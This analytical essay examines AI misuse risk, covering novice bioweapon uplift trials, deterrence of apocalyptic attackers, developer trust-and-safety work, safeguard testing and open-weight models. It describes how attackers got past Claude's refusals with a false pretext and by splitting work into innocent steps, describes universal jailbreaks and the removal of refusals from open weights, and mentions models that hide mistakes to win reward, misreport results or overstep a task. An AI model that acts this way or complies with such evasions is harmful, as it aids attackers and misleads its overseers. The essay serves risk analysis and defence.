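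History gives this argument some support. Aum Shinrikyo attempted at least six biological attacks between 1990 and 1995, according to a reconstruction led by former US Navy Secretary Richard Danzig, which Sørensen cites. All of them failed, although the cult had money, laboratories and members with science degrees. Islamic State put hundreds of people and more than ten million dollars a year into chemical and biological weapons. It carried out dozens of chemical attacks but never had a usable biological weapon. Sørensen concludes that neither group was stopped by a lack of information.

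But neither group had a patient expert who could look at a failed experiment and explain what had gone wrong, and textbooks don't provide the same help.

The CGSR participants also doubted that attacks are rare because they are technically difficult. If difficulty is the reason, AI that makes attacks easier will lead to more of them, but if the reason is that hardly anyone wants to spread disease, AI will change little until one of the few people who do gets hold of it.

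### A laboratory trial with novices

The best evidence on untrained attackers comes from a randomized trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The trial recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with almost no laboratory experience. They worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025, on five tasks that together model making a harmless virus from its genetic sequence.

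The researchers gave 76 participants ordinary internet access and another 77 the internet plus the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. The assessors did not know who had used AI.

Four participants with AI (5.2 percent) and five without (6.6 percent) completed the three central tasks, which was the main measure, so AI made no detectable difference. It may have helped with parts of the work. In the cell-growing task, 68.8 percent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of the others, a gap that just missed the usual standard for statistical significance. The AI group also got further on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The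 data are therefore compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate by about a quarter to more than doubling it.

The trial was also too small to measure the models' effect reliably. Its designers had expected 18.8 percent of the internet group and 40.4 percent of the AI group to complete the central tasks, but so few participants did that the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn novices into competent virologists, but it could easily have missed a smaller benefit.

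How long this result will hold depends partly on what held the novices back. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single model, which suggests that people learn laboratory work by watching it. People who used the models more did no better. But SecureBio and RAND later studied the participants' transcripts and found that the models often gave wrong advice, according to a summary in Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*, so a lack of hands-on skill was not the only barrier. Newer models could remove the barrier of bad advice even if novices are no more skilled.

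The trial was easier than a real attack in one respect, because the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials and split the work into separate tasks. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst that leading models could do. The trial also can't show whether AI would lead more people to try. Suppose ten groups attempt an attack in a decade, each with a 1 percent chance of success. The expected number of successes is 0.1. If AI multiplied each group's chance by 1.4, the expected number would rise to 0.14. If AI also doubled the number of groups that try, it would be 0.28.

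### Trained attackers

In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic stated that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but judged that the model had not crossed its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. The statement is consistent with the trial, which tested beginners using models about a year older. But it is a company's judgment of its own product, which is much weaker evidence than a randomized trial. No comparable public trial has tested well-resourced attackers.

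Denmark's government reached a similar view about who benefits. Its Centre for Biosecurity and Biopreparedness published a national assessment in June 2026, the first since 2020. In Sørensen's reading, the center thinks AI gives only a limited advantage to people without professional training, because chatbots still make mistakes that only an expert would catch. The advantage is significant for competent people, above all in developing new weapons. The center estimates that up to 30,000 people worldwide have a doctorate in virology that qualifies them for advanced work with viruses. It concludes that the risk depends more and more on people's intentions and less on what technology allows.

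The center cites two older studies with differing results. In a 2023 exercise at MIT, students spent an hour with a chatbot and obtained the outline of a plan for causing a pandemic. In a 2024 RAND study, teams playing attackers wrote equally viable plans with and without a language model. Both studies tested planning on paper with models that are now far out of date, so they provide little evidence about either novices or experts today.

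Filippa Lentzos of King's College London, quoted in enikos.gr's *MI5*, also considers established scientists and state laboratories the most serious concern at present, because AI strengthens expertise that they already have. The Atlantic Council's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) places the danger among less skilled people, and reports that controlled trials show uplift for those with only modest scientific training. The UK government doesn't distinguish between these groups when it warns that AI, cheaper DNA synthesis and laboratory robots together give more people the skills and knowledge for high-risk research.

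Sørensen concludes from the Danish assessment that researchers and AI companies test novices because novices are easy to test, and then build safeguards against them. A trained scientist developing a weapon asks a model the same questions about proteins and purification as thousands of honest colleagues, so no one can tell the purpose from the questions. The police have the same difficulty, since a laboratory developing a weapon can look much like one developing a vaccine.

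### What would defeat the defenses

How well the defenses work depends mostly on who is attacking.

| | Untrained group | Trained scientist with a laboratory | State program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | Applies through national law | Applies through national law | Binds members, but without inspections |
| Access rules | Strong obstacle | May already have permission | Little effect |
| DNA screening | Strong where suppliers take part | Weaker, because the customer looks legitimate | Little effect if the state makes its own DNA |
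| Police and intelligence | Strong, especially against large groups | Weaker, with fewer accomplices to notice | Foreign services can watch but not arrest |
| Public-health response | Same for all | Same for all | Same for all |

An average over all attackers can obscure the few who are most likely to succeed. Suppose that access rules, DNA screening and the police each stop half of the untrained groups they face, and that their failures are independent. One group in eight gets past all three. A scientist who already has permission and an honest-looking order history faces only the police, so half of these scientists get through. If 72 untrained groups and 8 trained scientists try, nine of the groups and four of the scientists will succeed. The scientists make a tenth of the attempts but account for almost a third of the successes. These numbers are invented and leave out skill, which would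 raise the scientists' share further.

AI could also move people from the first column of the table to the second. Sørensen thinks the need for a team is an underrated barrier, though she accepts the Danish center's view that current models are not close to replacing a team. Automated laboratories that run experiments for remote customers could eventually replace some of the practical skill as well, unless their operators check customers' requests.

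One weakness of DNA screening is that it relies on recognizing sequences already known to be dangerous. In October 2025, a team led by Eric Horvitz at Microsoft reported that AI design tools could produce altered versions of known toxins that screening software missed. The team responsibly gave the screening companies fixes before publishing. This shows that defenders can adapt, but in this case they depended on a well-meaning team finding the gap first.

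Such changes can also quickly make official assessments out of date. In 2025 the US National Academies found that no AI tool could design a completely new virus, and that making a design in the laboratory remained a significant barrier, as Homeland Security Newswire's *AI Tools Can Enhance U.S. Biosecurity* reported. By October 2026, RAND's *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026) had discussed an experiment in which AI models designed new viruses. The Academies' finding about design had therefore held for little more than a year, although the new viruses infect bacteria, not people, and a human pathogen would be a further step.

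Partial coverage is the easiest of these weaknesses to fix and perhaps the most serious until someone does. Even if nine in ten suppliers screen their orders, screening may stop fewer than nine in ten attackers, because a determined attacker can look for a supplier that doesn't screen. The few that don't therefore matter more than their market share suggests. American rules will take full effect in October 2027, more than two years after the novices in Boston finished their lab work, and even then privately funded buyers will be free to use suppliers that don't screen.

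## Whether punishment deters attackers who accept death

The law can protect people from an attacker by deterring him with the threat of punishment, arresting him before he succeeds, or controlling the materials he needs for a weapon. Only deterrence depends on his being afraid. Some of the people most likely to attempt a catastrophe expect to die in it, and others would welcome the collapse of society, so a prison sentence may not frighten them. Police have to stop these people if they are to keep the risk from AI misuse low.

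### Becker's model of deterrence

The standard model of deterrence comes from the economist Gary Becker. In *Crime and Punishment* (1974, first published in 1968), he argued that people commit a crime when they expect to get more from it than from spending their time and money on something else. Criminals may have the same motives as other people but stand to gain or lose different amounts.

In the simplest version, the offender cares only about the average outcome, and the threat of punishment deters him if

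chance of punishment × severity of punishment > gain from the crime

Suppose a theft would bring in $10,000 and the punishment would be as bad for the thief as losing $50,000. With a 10 percent chance of punishment, the expected cost is $5,000 and he steals. With a 30 percent chance, it is $15,000 and he doesn't. Doubling the severity would have the same effect as doubling the chance, without the expense of more police. Becker thought this might explain why England and America in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries caught few criminals but punished them harshly.

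Someone who expects to die in his attack doesn't expect to serve a sentence, so the severity of the punishment is close to zero for him. The left side of the formula, which multiplies severity by the probability of punishment, is then also close to zero, even if punishment is certain.

An attacker who welcomes collapse may expect to survive it and may dread prison, but he values the gain too much for prison to deter him. Making punishment more likely can't change this if even the full punishment matters less to him than the gain. For example, if prison is as bad for him as losing $50,000 and a successful attack is worth $1 million to him, even certain punishment won't deter him.

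These calculations assume that the police catch him afterwards. In Becker's model the offender keeps his gain even if a court convicts him, but an attacker whom the police arrest beforehand gets nothing. For someone who will lose his life or freedom whether he succeeds or fails, an attempt is worthwhile only if

chance of success × value of success > value of what he gives up

If an attacker expects to die whether or not he succeeds, and values success three times as much as his life, he will give up once the police have more than a two-thirds chance of stopping him. If he values it a hundred times as much, deterring him takes more than a 99 percent chance. But police who stop 90 percent of plots will stop 90 percent of plots by people like him, whether or not the risk of failure deters any of them.

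### What deters ordinary criminals

Research on crime supports spending on detection over harsher sentences. The National Institute of Justice (NIJ), the US Justice Department's research agency, summarizes work by the criminologist Daniel Nagin in *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), which calls the chance of being caught a "vastly more powerful deterrent" than the punishment. One reason is that criminals know little about the penalties for particular crimes. There is no proof that the death penalty deters murder. Nagin's *Deterrence* narrows the claim to the certainty of arrest, and NIJ reports no evidence that raising the chance of conviction or imprisonment adds to the effect.

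Economists have reached a similar view. In *Criminal Deterrence*, Chalfin and McCrary (2017) found considerable evidence that crime responds to policing and to the availability of decent legal jobs, but far less evidence that it responds to the severity of sentences. In *Perceptual Deterrence*, the psychologist Tom Tyler (2025) agrees that people respond most to how likely they think punishment is, but he regards deterrence of any kind as an expensive way to get small improvements in behavior.

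A law that doubled the sentence for AI-assisted terrorism would probably achieve little. Deterrence research can't show how much increased detection would help against apocalyptic attackers, because there are too few of them to affect crime statistics. Visible police may deter a burglar who could rob another house later, but an attacker who accepts death may only become more careful.

### Deterring terrorists through other people

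After September 11, 2001, many experts concluded that governments could not deter terrorists. They thought terrorists were irrational, willing to die, and too hard to find to retaliate against. Suicide attacks also increased, from 41 in the 1980s to 174 between 2000 and 2003.

Trager and Zagorcheva (2005) disputed this in *Deterring Terrorism*. They pointed out that terrorist groups usually rank their priorities and choose tactics that serve them, and that deterrence requires only that they give some weight to what they might lose or gain. Besides the person who dies in it, a large attack needs leaders, financiers, suppliers and sympathisers, many of whom want to keep their lives and property. A banker willing to send money to a bomber may stop if he sees the authorities trace and punish other donors.

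Trager and Zagorcheva also argued that it is easier to deter people early in a plot. Mohamed Atta began planning and recruiting for the September 11 attacks in Hamburg as early as 1996, and over the next five years he and his associates arranged money, visas and flying lessons. Success is uncertain at the start of such a plot. If the chance of success is 10 percent at the start and 90 percent on the final morning, the attack is worth nine times as much to the plotters on the final morning, so a ninth of the expected punishment would be enough to deter them at the start. Some people who would die in an attack that was certain to succeed may be unwilling to begin one that will probably fail.

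Governments can also deter a group by threatening its cause. Many groups that might help international terrorists care more about a local conflict. In the Philippines, the government and the United States accommodated some aims of the Moro Islamic Liberation Front, a separatist movement, and could withdraw that accommodation if the movement worked with al-Qaida. Trager and Zagorcheva thought this approach was the best way to keep the two groups apart.

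A government can deter a group only if both prefer some outcome to an all-out fight. Trager and Zagorcheva accept that deterrence is impossible if their preferences are exactly opposed. A government can offer autonomy to a separatist group, but it has nothing to offer a cult that wants the end of the world. If the cult needs suppliers, the government might still deter them.

### Aum Shinrikyo

On March 20, 1995, members of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released the nerve agent sarin on Tokyo subway trains. The attack eventually killed 13 people and injured more than 5,500, according to Jean Pascal Zanders in *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*.

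The 1996 journal article *Chemical/Biological Terrorism* reports that the cult had about 50,000 members, most of them in Russia, and more than $1 billion in assets. Police later discovered that it had acquired more than 100 tons of chemical ingredients.

The authorities had also had warnings. According to *Aum Shinrikyo* (2011), a page from the Washington research center CNAS, the cult had already carried out other attacks with chemical and biological weapons. In June 1994 it released sarin in the city of Matsumoto and killed eight people. Police at first suspected a local man whose own wife had been poisoned. Later that year they found chemical traces of sarin near one of the cult's compounds, and a newspaper reported the discovery on January 1, 1995. Police planned a large raid for March 22. The cult learned that a raid was coming and attacked the trains on March 20, hoping to disrupt the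 investigation.

The police had identified the right group and were about to act, but the cult attacked first. The investigation may have brought the attack forward, but probably also made it less deadly. The cult had destroyed most of its sarin after the newspaper report and made the batch for Tokyo in a hurry. The result was impure, and the attackers spread it by piercing plastic bags with umbrellas and leaving the liquid to evaporate.

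Punishment evidently did not deter Aum Shinrikyo's leaders, even though Japan had the death penalty. NTI's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* mentions later interviews with members on death row. But the leaders were afraid of a raid, and earlier fears of one had repeatedly interrupted their biological program. They were willing to kill on a huge scale but wanted to remain free to continue, which gave the police some influence that they would not have had over someone planning to die.

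The case offers less hope that attackers can be deterred by making success doubtful. The cult ran the most extensive biological weapons program of any known non-state group but never carried out a successful biological attack. Bleek concludes in *Aum Shinrikyo's biological weapons efforts* that repeated failure did not dissuade it. Its chemists did better than its biologists. Richard Danzig, who led a study of the cult, explained in Global Security Newswire's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) that a trained person can make a chemical weapon by following a recipe, while growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel". The cult's own failings limited the deaths at least as much as the police did, and a group with better scientists might not have given police a second chance after Matsumoto.

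### The Vulnerable World Hypothesis

Aum needed a great deal of money and many people to kill 13. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks what would happen if mass killing became easy. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), and nobody has yet drawn a black one, a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. He thinks this has been luck. Atomic bombs need plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make, but nobody knew in advance that they would. If a sheet of glass, some metal and a battery had been enough to make one, anyone with a grievance could have destroyed a city.

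Bostrom's hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably prevent secret crimes by individuals, no global authority can make states cooperate when the stakes are highest, and people have a wide range of motives. He defines devastation as the death of at least 15 percent of the world's population, or a drop in global output of more than half that lasts over a decade. He considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true.

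The "apocalyptic residual" consists of people who would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom finds it plausible that it includes more than one person in a million, which would be over 8,000 people today. The formula for deterrence implies that even certain capture would not deter them.

Bostrom estimates that persuading half of the willing attackers to change their minds would reduce the risk from cheap weapons by only about 5 or 10 percent, because nobody knows how many attackers a future weapon would require. The number might be anywhere from one to 100,000, a range of five factors of ten. Halving the number of willing attackers matters only if the requirement falls between the old number and the new one. If each factor of ten is equally likely, the chance of that is about 6 percent, because a halving covers about 0.3 of the five factors.

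Bostrom concludes that a general defense against such weapons would need extremely effective preventive policing. In one version he describes, everyone wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones. AI systems analyze the recordings as they arrive and pass anything suspicious to a human officer, who can question the wearer or send police. He calculates that monitoring the whole world would cost $140 per person a year, less than 1 percent of global output.

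He does not recommend building this. He told the Oxford student newspaper Cherwell that the paper "doesn't exactly argue for mass surveillance" but identifies what a general defense would require. In the paper, he acknowledges that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion. He also suggests narrower measures for biology, such as having a few closely watched companies make all synthetic DNA.

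*On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a forum reply, objects that few people want to cause a global catastrophe. The objection has some force, because Bostrom's figure of one in a million is a guess. If the true figure were one in a hundred million, there would be about 80 such people, and most would lack the skill for anything difficult. But if one untrained person could use a weapon to kill billions, 80 would be far too many. The objection is therefore a good reason to doubt that we are in danger now, but a weaker reason to think we will stay safe as weapons become easier to make.

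False alarms are a more practical problem. In a country of 100 million people where 100 are plotting an attack, a monitoring system that flags 99 percent of plotters and wrongly flags one innocent person in a thousand would flag 99 plotters and about 100,000 innocent people. Bostrom imagines that after the loss of a few cities the public might agree to imprison a hundred innocent people for every real plotter, but this system would flag about a thousand for each plotter. Police could investigate the people flagged instead of imprisoning them, but that takes time, and treating so many people as suspects could give some of them a new grievance.

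### Whether AI helps plotters or police more

Even a perfect surveillance system can prevent an attack only if police can reach the attacker before the attack is finished. Bostrom fears that governments might have only hours or days to respond after someone publishes an easy method of mass destruction, which is too little time to build such a system.

AI could shorten the time it takes to prepare an attack. Suppose police have a 10 percent chance each month of discovering a given plot. A plot that takes twelve months has a 28 percent chance of going undetected. If an AI system's advice cuts the work to three months, that chance rises to 73 percent. If AI also helps investigators, so that they discover 30 percent of plots each month, the chance falls to 34 percent. In this invented example, police have to triple their monthly discovery rate to keep a plot's chance of going undetected roughly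 where it was before AI.

If AI replaces accomplices, it weakens deterrence as well as detection. Trager and Zagorcheva's best deterrence methods work on financiers, suppliers and other helpers, and a lone attacker using AI may need little help. This is a stronger reason to worry about AI than the possibility that it will make more people want to attack.

Investigators gain most when a plot has to leave physical traces. Software can already search video, purchases and travel records faster than any team of detectives. Bostrom sees a strong trend towards states being able to monitor physical activity, but a less certain one online, where encryption and anonymity tools help people hide. If a plotter uses an open-weight model, the developer also has no request to report to the police. But to make a biological weapon, he still has to obtain equipment and spend weeks or months in a laboratory,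 which gives police time to find him if they know what to look for.

Police can still arrest people who accept death, so they keep some of their advantage over human attackers even when punishment does not deter them. This advantage is much smaller in a cyberattack, which may involve no physical preparation for police to notice and may be over in minutes. Police will usually be too late to prevent the damage, so protection has to come mostly from the security of the target's own computers.

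## What developers' trust-and-safety teams can stop

A plotter who asks a chatbot for help reveals something about his plan to the company that runs it, often weeks before he acts. This gives the company's trust-and-safety team a chance to stop him before the police have heard of him. How much misuse risk these teams remove depends on how many dangerous customers they miss and how many people avoid them by running an open-weight model on their own computers.

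### How the safeguards work

A developer starts with usage rules, which forbid uses such as fraud and weapons design and can exclude whole countries. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, don't accept customers in China.

The developer then trains the model to refuse forbidden requests, partly on examples of good refusals. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of AI developers, this training changes the model's behavior without removing the information it contains, so the model may still give a harmful answer to an unusual request.

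A second barrier is the classifier, a separate program, often itself a language model, that estimates how likely the customer's request and the model's answer are to be harmful. If the estimate is too high, the system blocks the exchange. A customer can sometimes get around this by splitting a harmful project into steps that each look innocent. A stricter classifier catches more of these steps but also blocks more honest scientists.

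Trust-and-safety teams monitor accounts for patterns that no single request reveals, such as a customer repeatedly asking about the same dangerous subject in different ways. This works only if the developer keeps records of the conversations, and some business customers use services that don't keep them.

Developers can also check who their customers are. They may ask for proof of identity, or offer the riskiest functions only to organisations they have vetted, as OpenAI did in September 2026 with the most advanced cyber functions of GPT-6 Astra. Criminals can use stolen documents to pass identity checks, and software that hides their location to get round national restrictions.

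When investigators decide that a customer is dangerous, they ban their accounts, warn other companies and sometimes report them to the authorities. The report may matter most, because a banned customer can open another account, which an arrest would usually prevent.

Before chatbots became popular, social-media companies hired staff to remove spam, propaganda and networks of fake accounts, and AI developers have since adopted their methods. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) linked ChatGPT accounts to apparently fake accounts on X and rated the campaign on the Breakout Scale, which measures how far an influence operation has spread. The two industries also exchange leads. A tip from WhatsApp started the investigation in OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026).

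A chatbot is harder to moderate than a social network in one respect. Users of a social network can see and report each other's harmful posts, but only the customer and the developer can see a conversation with a chatbot. The developer also rarely learns what the customer did with the answers.

### What developers have caught

Most of the misuse that developers report is ordinary crime, spying and propaganda. OpenAI (2025) reported disrupting more than 40 networks since February 2024. It found attackers mostly "bolt AI onto old playbooks" to work faster, without gaining new ways to attack. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) described a large extortion scheme and a criminal with only basic coding skills who sold ransomware written by AI. Between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic banned 832 accounts for breaking its rules on cyber misuse.

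The figures in the threat reports count only the people the companies caught. Anthropic's 832 bans would be an excellent result if it missed eight hackers, but a poor one if it missed 8,000. We therefore can't work out from the reports what share of the risk these teams remove.

A ban can also get credit for ending a campaign that would have failed anyway. In a campaign that OpenAI described in June 2026, Chinese operators posed as Americans and blamed data centers for high electricity prices. OpenAI banned their accounts, but most of their posts had attracted little or no attention.

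Other bans came after serious harm. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In one, criminals with suspected links to the ShinyHunters group stole more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider. For about three weeks, they also used an AI access key stolen from a victim to attack other organisations. In Mali, someone who was probably a consultant to the state intelligence service used Claude, Anthropic's model, to build a surveillance platform covering about 25 million SIM cards. Anthropic banned the account but could not switch off the platform, which ran on local models.

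Anthropic chose these cases because they were unusual, so they don't show how often bans come too late, but they do show why misuse may be hard to detect from a single conversation. A Chinese company ran more than 4,700 invented characters on its dating apps, and they talked to at least 25,000 people in two weeks. The instructions Claude received looked like an ordinary request for role-play. Claude refused an Iranian attacker's openly malicious requests nine times out of ten, but the safeguards were less reliable when he spread the work over many small sessions.

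### The GTG-1002 campaign

The most closely studied case of a developer catching skilled attackers is a spying campaign from September 2025. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group that the company named GTG-1002.

The group chose about 30 targets, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. It used Claude Code, a version of Claude that can write and run programs. The operators claimed to work for security firms that were testing their clients' defenses, and their software divided each attack into tasks that looked legitimate on their own. Claude searched the targets' networks for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, tried stolen passwords and sorted the data it found. Human operators approved the most important steps. In one example,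 Claude worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes.

The attackers used a false story to get past Claude's trained refusals, but Anthropic says their sustained activity, which peaked at several requests a second, eventually led to their detection. Over the next ten days, investigators worked out the extent of the campaign, banned accounts as they found them, and alerted victims and the authorities.

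Anthropic may have acted in time to protect most of the 30 targets. But the group had already broken into a handful of them and taken data, and it had apparently passed its access on to other teams, who could use it without Claude. Some of the attackers' difficulties also came from Claude's errors rather than from safeguards, and more reliable models would remove them. Claude sometimes claimed to have found passwords that didn't work, or presented public information as a discovery, so the operators had to check its results.

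Some security researchers outside the company doubted Anthropic's account, particularly its estimate that AI did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. Anthropic had not published technical traces, such as the internet addresses the attackers used, that would have let other defenders check the story. Critics also pointed out that an AI company benefits when people think its product is powerful. These are good reasons to be cautious about how much Claude did by itself. They are weaker reasons to doubt that the break-ins happened, since a company gains little by inventing crimes that its own safeguards failed to prevent. (In its 2026 report, Anthropic did publish such traces for several operations.)

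Anthropic noticed GTG-1002 because of a burst of activity. That method may not work against someone planning a biological attack, who might ask only a few dozen questions over several months. Investigators can limit the damage from a spying campaign after its first few successes, but a single successful biological attack might be catastrophic.

### Two hundred attempts

A team that stops 99 percent of attempted frauds has nearly solved the problem, since losses should fall by about 99 percent. Stopping 99 percent of attempts at a catastrophe may not be nearly enough. If the attempts are independent and the safeguards stop each one with probability *s*, then over *n* attempts

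chance that at least one succeeds = 1 − *s*ⁿ

If safeguards stop each attempt with probability *s* = 0.99 and there are *n* = 200 attempts, the chance that all of them fail is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13 percent, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 87 percent. To bring that down to 1 percent, the safeguards would have to stop 99.995 percent of attempts.

Real attempts are not independent, because attackers often rely on the same weakness. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that a model has a flaw that every attacker knows, and that its safeguards otherwise stop everyone. Each attempt still has a 99 percent chance of failing, but all 200 now succeed or fail together. The chance of at least one success is therefore only 1 percent, though a single success means all 200 succeed.

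An attempt's odds of success also depend on what people have learned from earlier ones. The odds rise as attackers tell one another what works, and fall as developers study the same attempts and repair the weaknesses. A developer that repairs flaws within hours could do much better than the formula's estimate, and one that takes months could do worse.

Bans reduce the number of attempts. Suppose the 200 attempts come from 20 people who would each try ten times, and that the developer bans everyone it stops.

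| | Maximum attempts | Chance that at least one succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Bans have no effect | 200 | 87% |
| Everyone returns once after a ban | 40 | 33% |
| Every ban is permanent | 20 | 18% |

Bans work in this example, but the benefit depends on keeping banned users out. The developer also has to recognize when a blocked request came from an attacker. If a classifier blocks the request and nobody investigates, the attacker can try again from the same account.

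Determined customers have come back quickly after being banned. In May 2026, Anthropic banned the operators of a service that gave scientists in unsupported countries secret access to Claude, and they were back within days. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes another repeat offender, an influence operation that probably came from Russia. In the largest example, Anthropic accuses people affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba of using nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers and train their own models on them. When Anthropic banned those accounts, the people using them moved to another set. A lone terrorist would probably lack these operators' money and organisation, but might be able to buy access from the same resellers.

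In all these calculations, success means only that the attacker gets the model's help, and he may still fail in the laboratory. If one in a hundred people who got help went on to cause a catastrophe, 200 independent attempts would carry about a 2 percent risk of catastrophe. Safeguards that look inadequate on their own can therefore be useful alongside DNA screening and police work.

### How well safeguards survive outside tests

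The best public evidence on safeguards comes from testers who try to defeat them with the developers' cooperation. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, summarizes two years of tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which has studied more than 30 leading AI systems.

In every system whose safeguards it tested, AISI found a "universal jailbreak", a method that gets past the safeguards for many different forbidden requests. Answers obtained this way were almost as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards.

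Some safeguards had improved a great deal. AISI compared two models, released six months apart, on requests related to biological weapons. An expert needed ten minutes to defeat the earlier model's safeguards, using a weakness that was already public, but needed more than seven hours and a new method to defeat the later model's. AISI expects a novice would need far longer.

The time an expert needs is an incomplete measure of the danger, though seven hours is not long for a group that has spent years planning an attack. A real attacker might attract the developer's attention during those seven hours and lose his account. The tests also measured whether a model complied with a request, and a novice may not be able to use even a correct answer.

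The improvement was uneven. Biological misuse was among the best-defended subjects, and AISI often found safeguards in other areas much easier to get past. Simple, widely known methods still got past the safeguards of some recent models. More capable models were not reliably safer, since capability explained only about a tenth of the variation in how well models resisted attack. AISI thinks the difference between models comes mostly from how much effort and money a company puts into its defenses.

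These results count against a simple version of the argument from incentives. Some developers have worked hard to prevent misuse that could cause a catastrophe, even though most of the victims would not be their customers. But the argument also implies that criminals will move to the most permissive model, and the wide differences between companies make that easy. The reseller that Anthropic banned used software to do this automatically, sending competitors' models the biology questions that Claude would refuse.

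### Scientists with plausible reasons

The users of that service included virologists. Anthropic discovered it after a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application to study changes that could make the chikungunya virus spread more easily and escape the immune system. Such work could help scientists design a vaccine, but it could also help someone make a weapon. According to the application, the work would take place at a military research institute.

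Anthropic published four other biology cases alongside it. In one, a researcher spent weeks using Claude to plan experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Classifiers on Anthropic's stronger models would have blocked the work, so the researcher used weaker ones, which in Anthropic's view gave mostly clerical help. The safeguards reduced the help the researcher got but did not end the project.

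The classifiers let through most of the work in the other three cases. In about an hour, one customer used Claude Opus 5, a much stronger model, to draft a grant application on how relatives of smallpox evade the immune system. Two other researchers used Claude to study or redesign toxins, and one told it to describe certain proteins vaguely in official progress reports. Anthropic had designed its classifier to keep novices from making known biological weapons, but these people were trained scientists doing new work.

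Anthropic does not claim that any of them intended harm, and its classifier could not determine whether they did. The cases support Sørensen's criticism that AI companies build their safeguards around novices.

Anthropic concludes that it should offer its models' most powerful biology capabilities only to users whose identity and institution it has checked. This would help against a terrorist posing as a scientist, but much less against a real scientist who secretly intends harm or a state that can vouch for its own laboratory.

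### Open-weight models and the time they leave

Almost none of these safeguards work once a developer publishes a model's weights. Users can cheaply train away the refusals and leave out the classifiers, and the developer can't ban them or fix flaws in their copies. Removing dangerous material from the training data may help, because the model then has less to reveal. AISI sees early evidence for this approach but doesn't yet know how well it works in practice.

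The UK institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, jointly tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The Decoder reported that the model's safeguards did not block requests to develop attack code or carry out hacking. Kimi K3 was far behind the best American models at offensive cyber tasks but better than other open-weight models.

The lag between closed and open-weight models therefore partly determines how long safeguards on closed models can hold back a dangerous ability. In May 2026, the research group Epoch AI put the average lag since January at four months on its general index of capabilities, a gap similar to that between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. For computer security, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gave a lag of four to seven months in July 2026, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

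Copying may be helping to keep the lag short. A model trained on Claude's answers can acquire some of Claude's abilities without its safeguards. Anthropic attributes more than 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July 2026 to Alibaba's operation, and makes similar accusations against Moonshot and DeepSeek, which also publish open-weight models. Anthropic competes with these companies and so has an interest in accusing them, but American security agencies also accused Chinese AI companies of systematic copying in the same week, according to CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds*.

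AISI argues that delay is still valuable despite the problem of open-weight models. It describes an "adaptation buffer", the time between when defenders learn of a dangerous ability and when attackers can use it cheaply. Each new generation of closed models gives defenders another buffer, and a developer can lengthen it by giving them access before releasing a model to the public.

A four-month lead gives software companies time to use the closed model to find and fix many flaws in their products before an open-weight model can find them. The benefit is smaller for hospitals and power companies that are slow to install the fixes.

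Biological defenses take longer to build. Britain aims to develop a vaccine in slightly less than four months, but nobody can start on a vaccine for a new pathogen before identifying it. Governments have also needed far more than four months to write rules on DNA screening. A four-month lag gives them time to use existing controls, but probably not to create new ones.

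## Whether commercial pressure reaches the dangerous kinds of misalignment

A developer whose model keeps deleting customers' files will fix it. Customers notice the fault in ordinary use, the developer loses money or expects to, and its engineers find the cause and remove it. The argument that misuse will outlast misalignment depends on this process also working for faults that could kill a million people.

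### Where the repair can fail

For commercial pressure to correct a fault, the fault has to appear while people can still correct it, and the customer has to recognise it. The first may not happen if the model misbehaves only when it has a great deal to gain. The second is difficult because people often buy a model's work when they can't do it themselves or don't have the time, so they judge it by how good it looks. Training can make this worse if people reward a model for answers that look right, because a model that hides its mistakes well will then earn more reward than one that admits them.

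Even a fault that the customer sees may cost the developer nothing. The customer may put up with it because competing models are worse, because switching is expensive, or because he profits from it. Suppose an AI sales agent wins contracts by reading a competitor's email, which nobody asked it to do. The agent's owner gains business at the expense of the competitor, who may not be the developer's customer. Such misalignment harms third parties just as misuse does, and the developer has the same weak reason to prevent it.

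Engineers who try to fix a fault may remove only the symptom. They cannot just delete the unwanted behavior, because nobody wrote it into the model as a line of code. They can train the model on the cases that customers reported until it behaves well in those cases. The complaints and the commercial pressure then stop, even if the cause remains.

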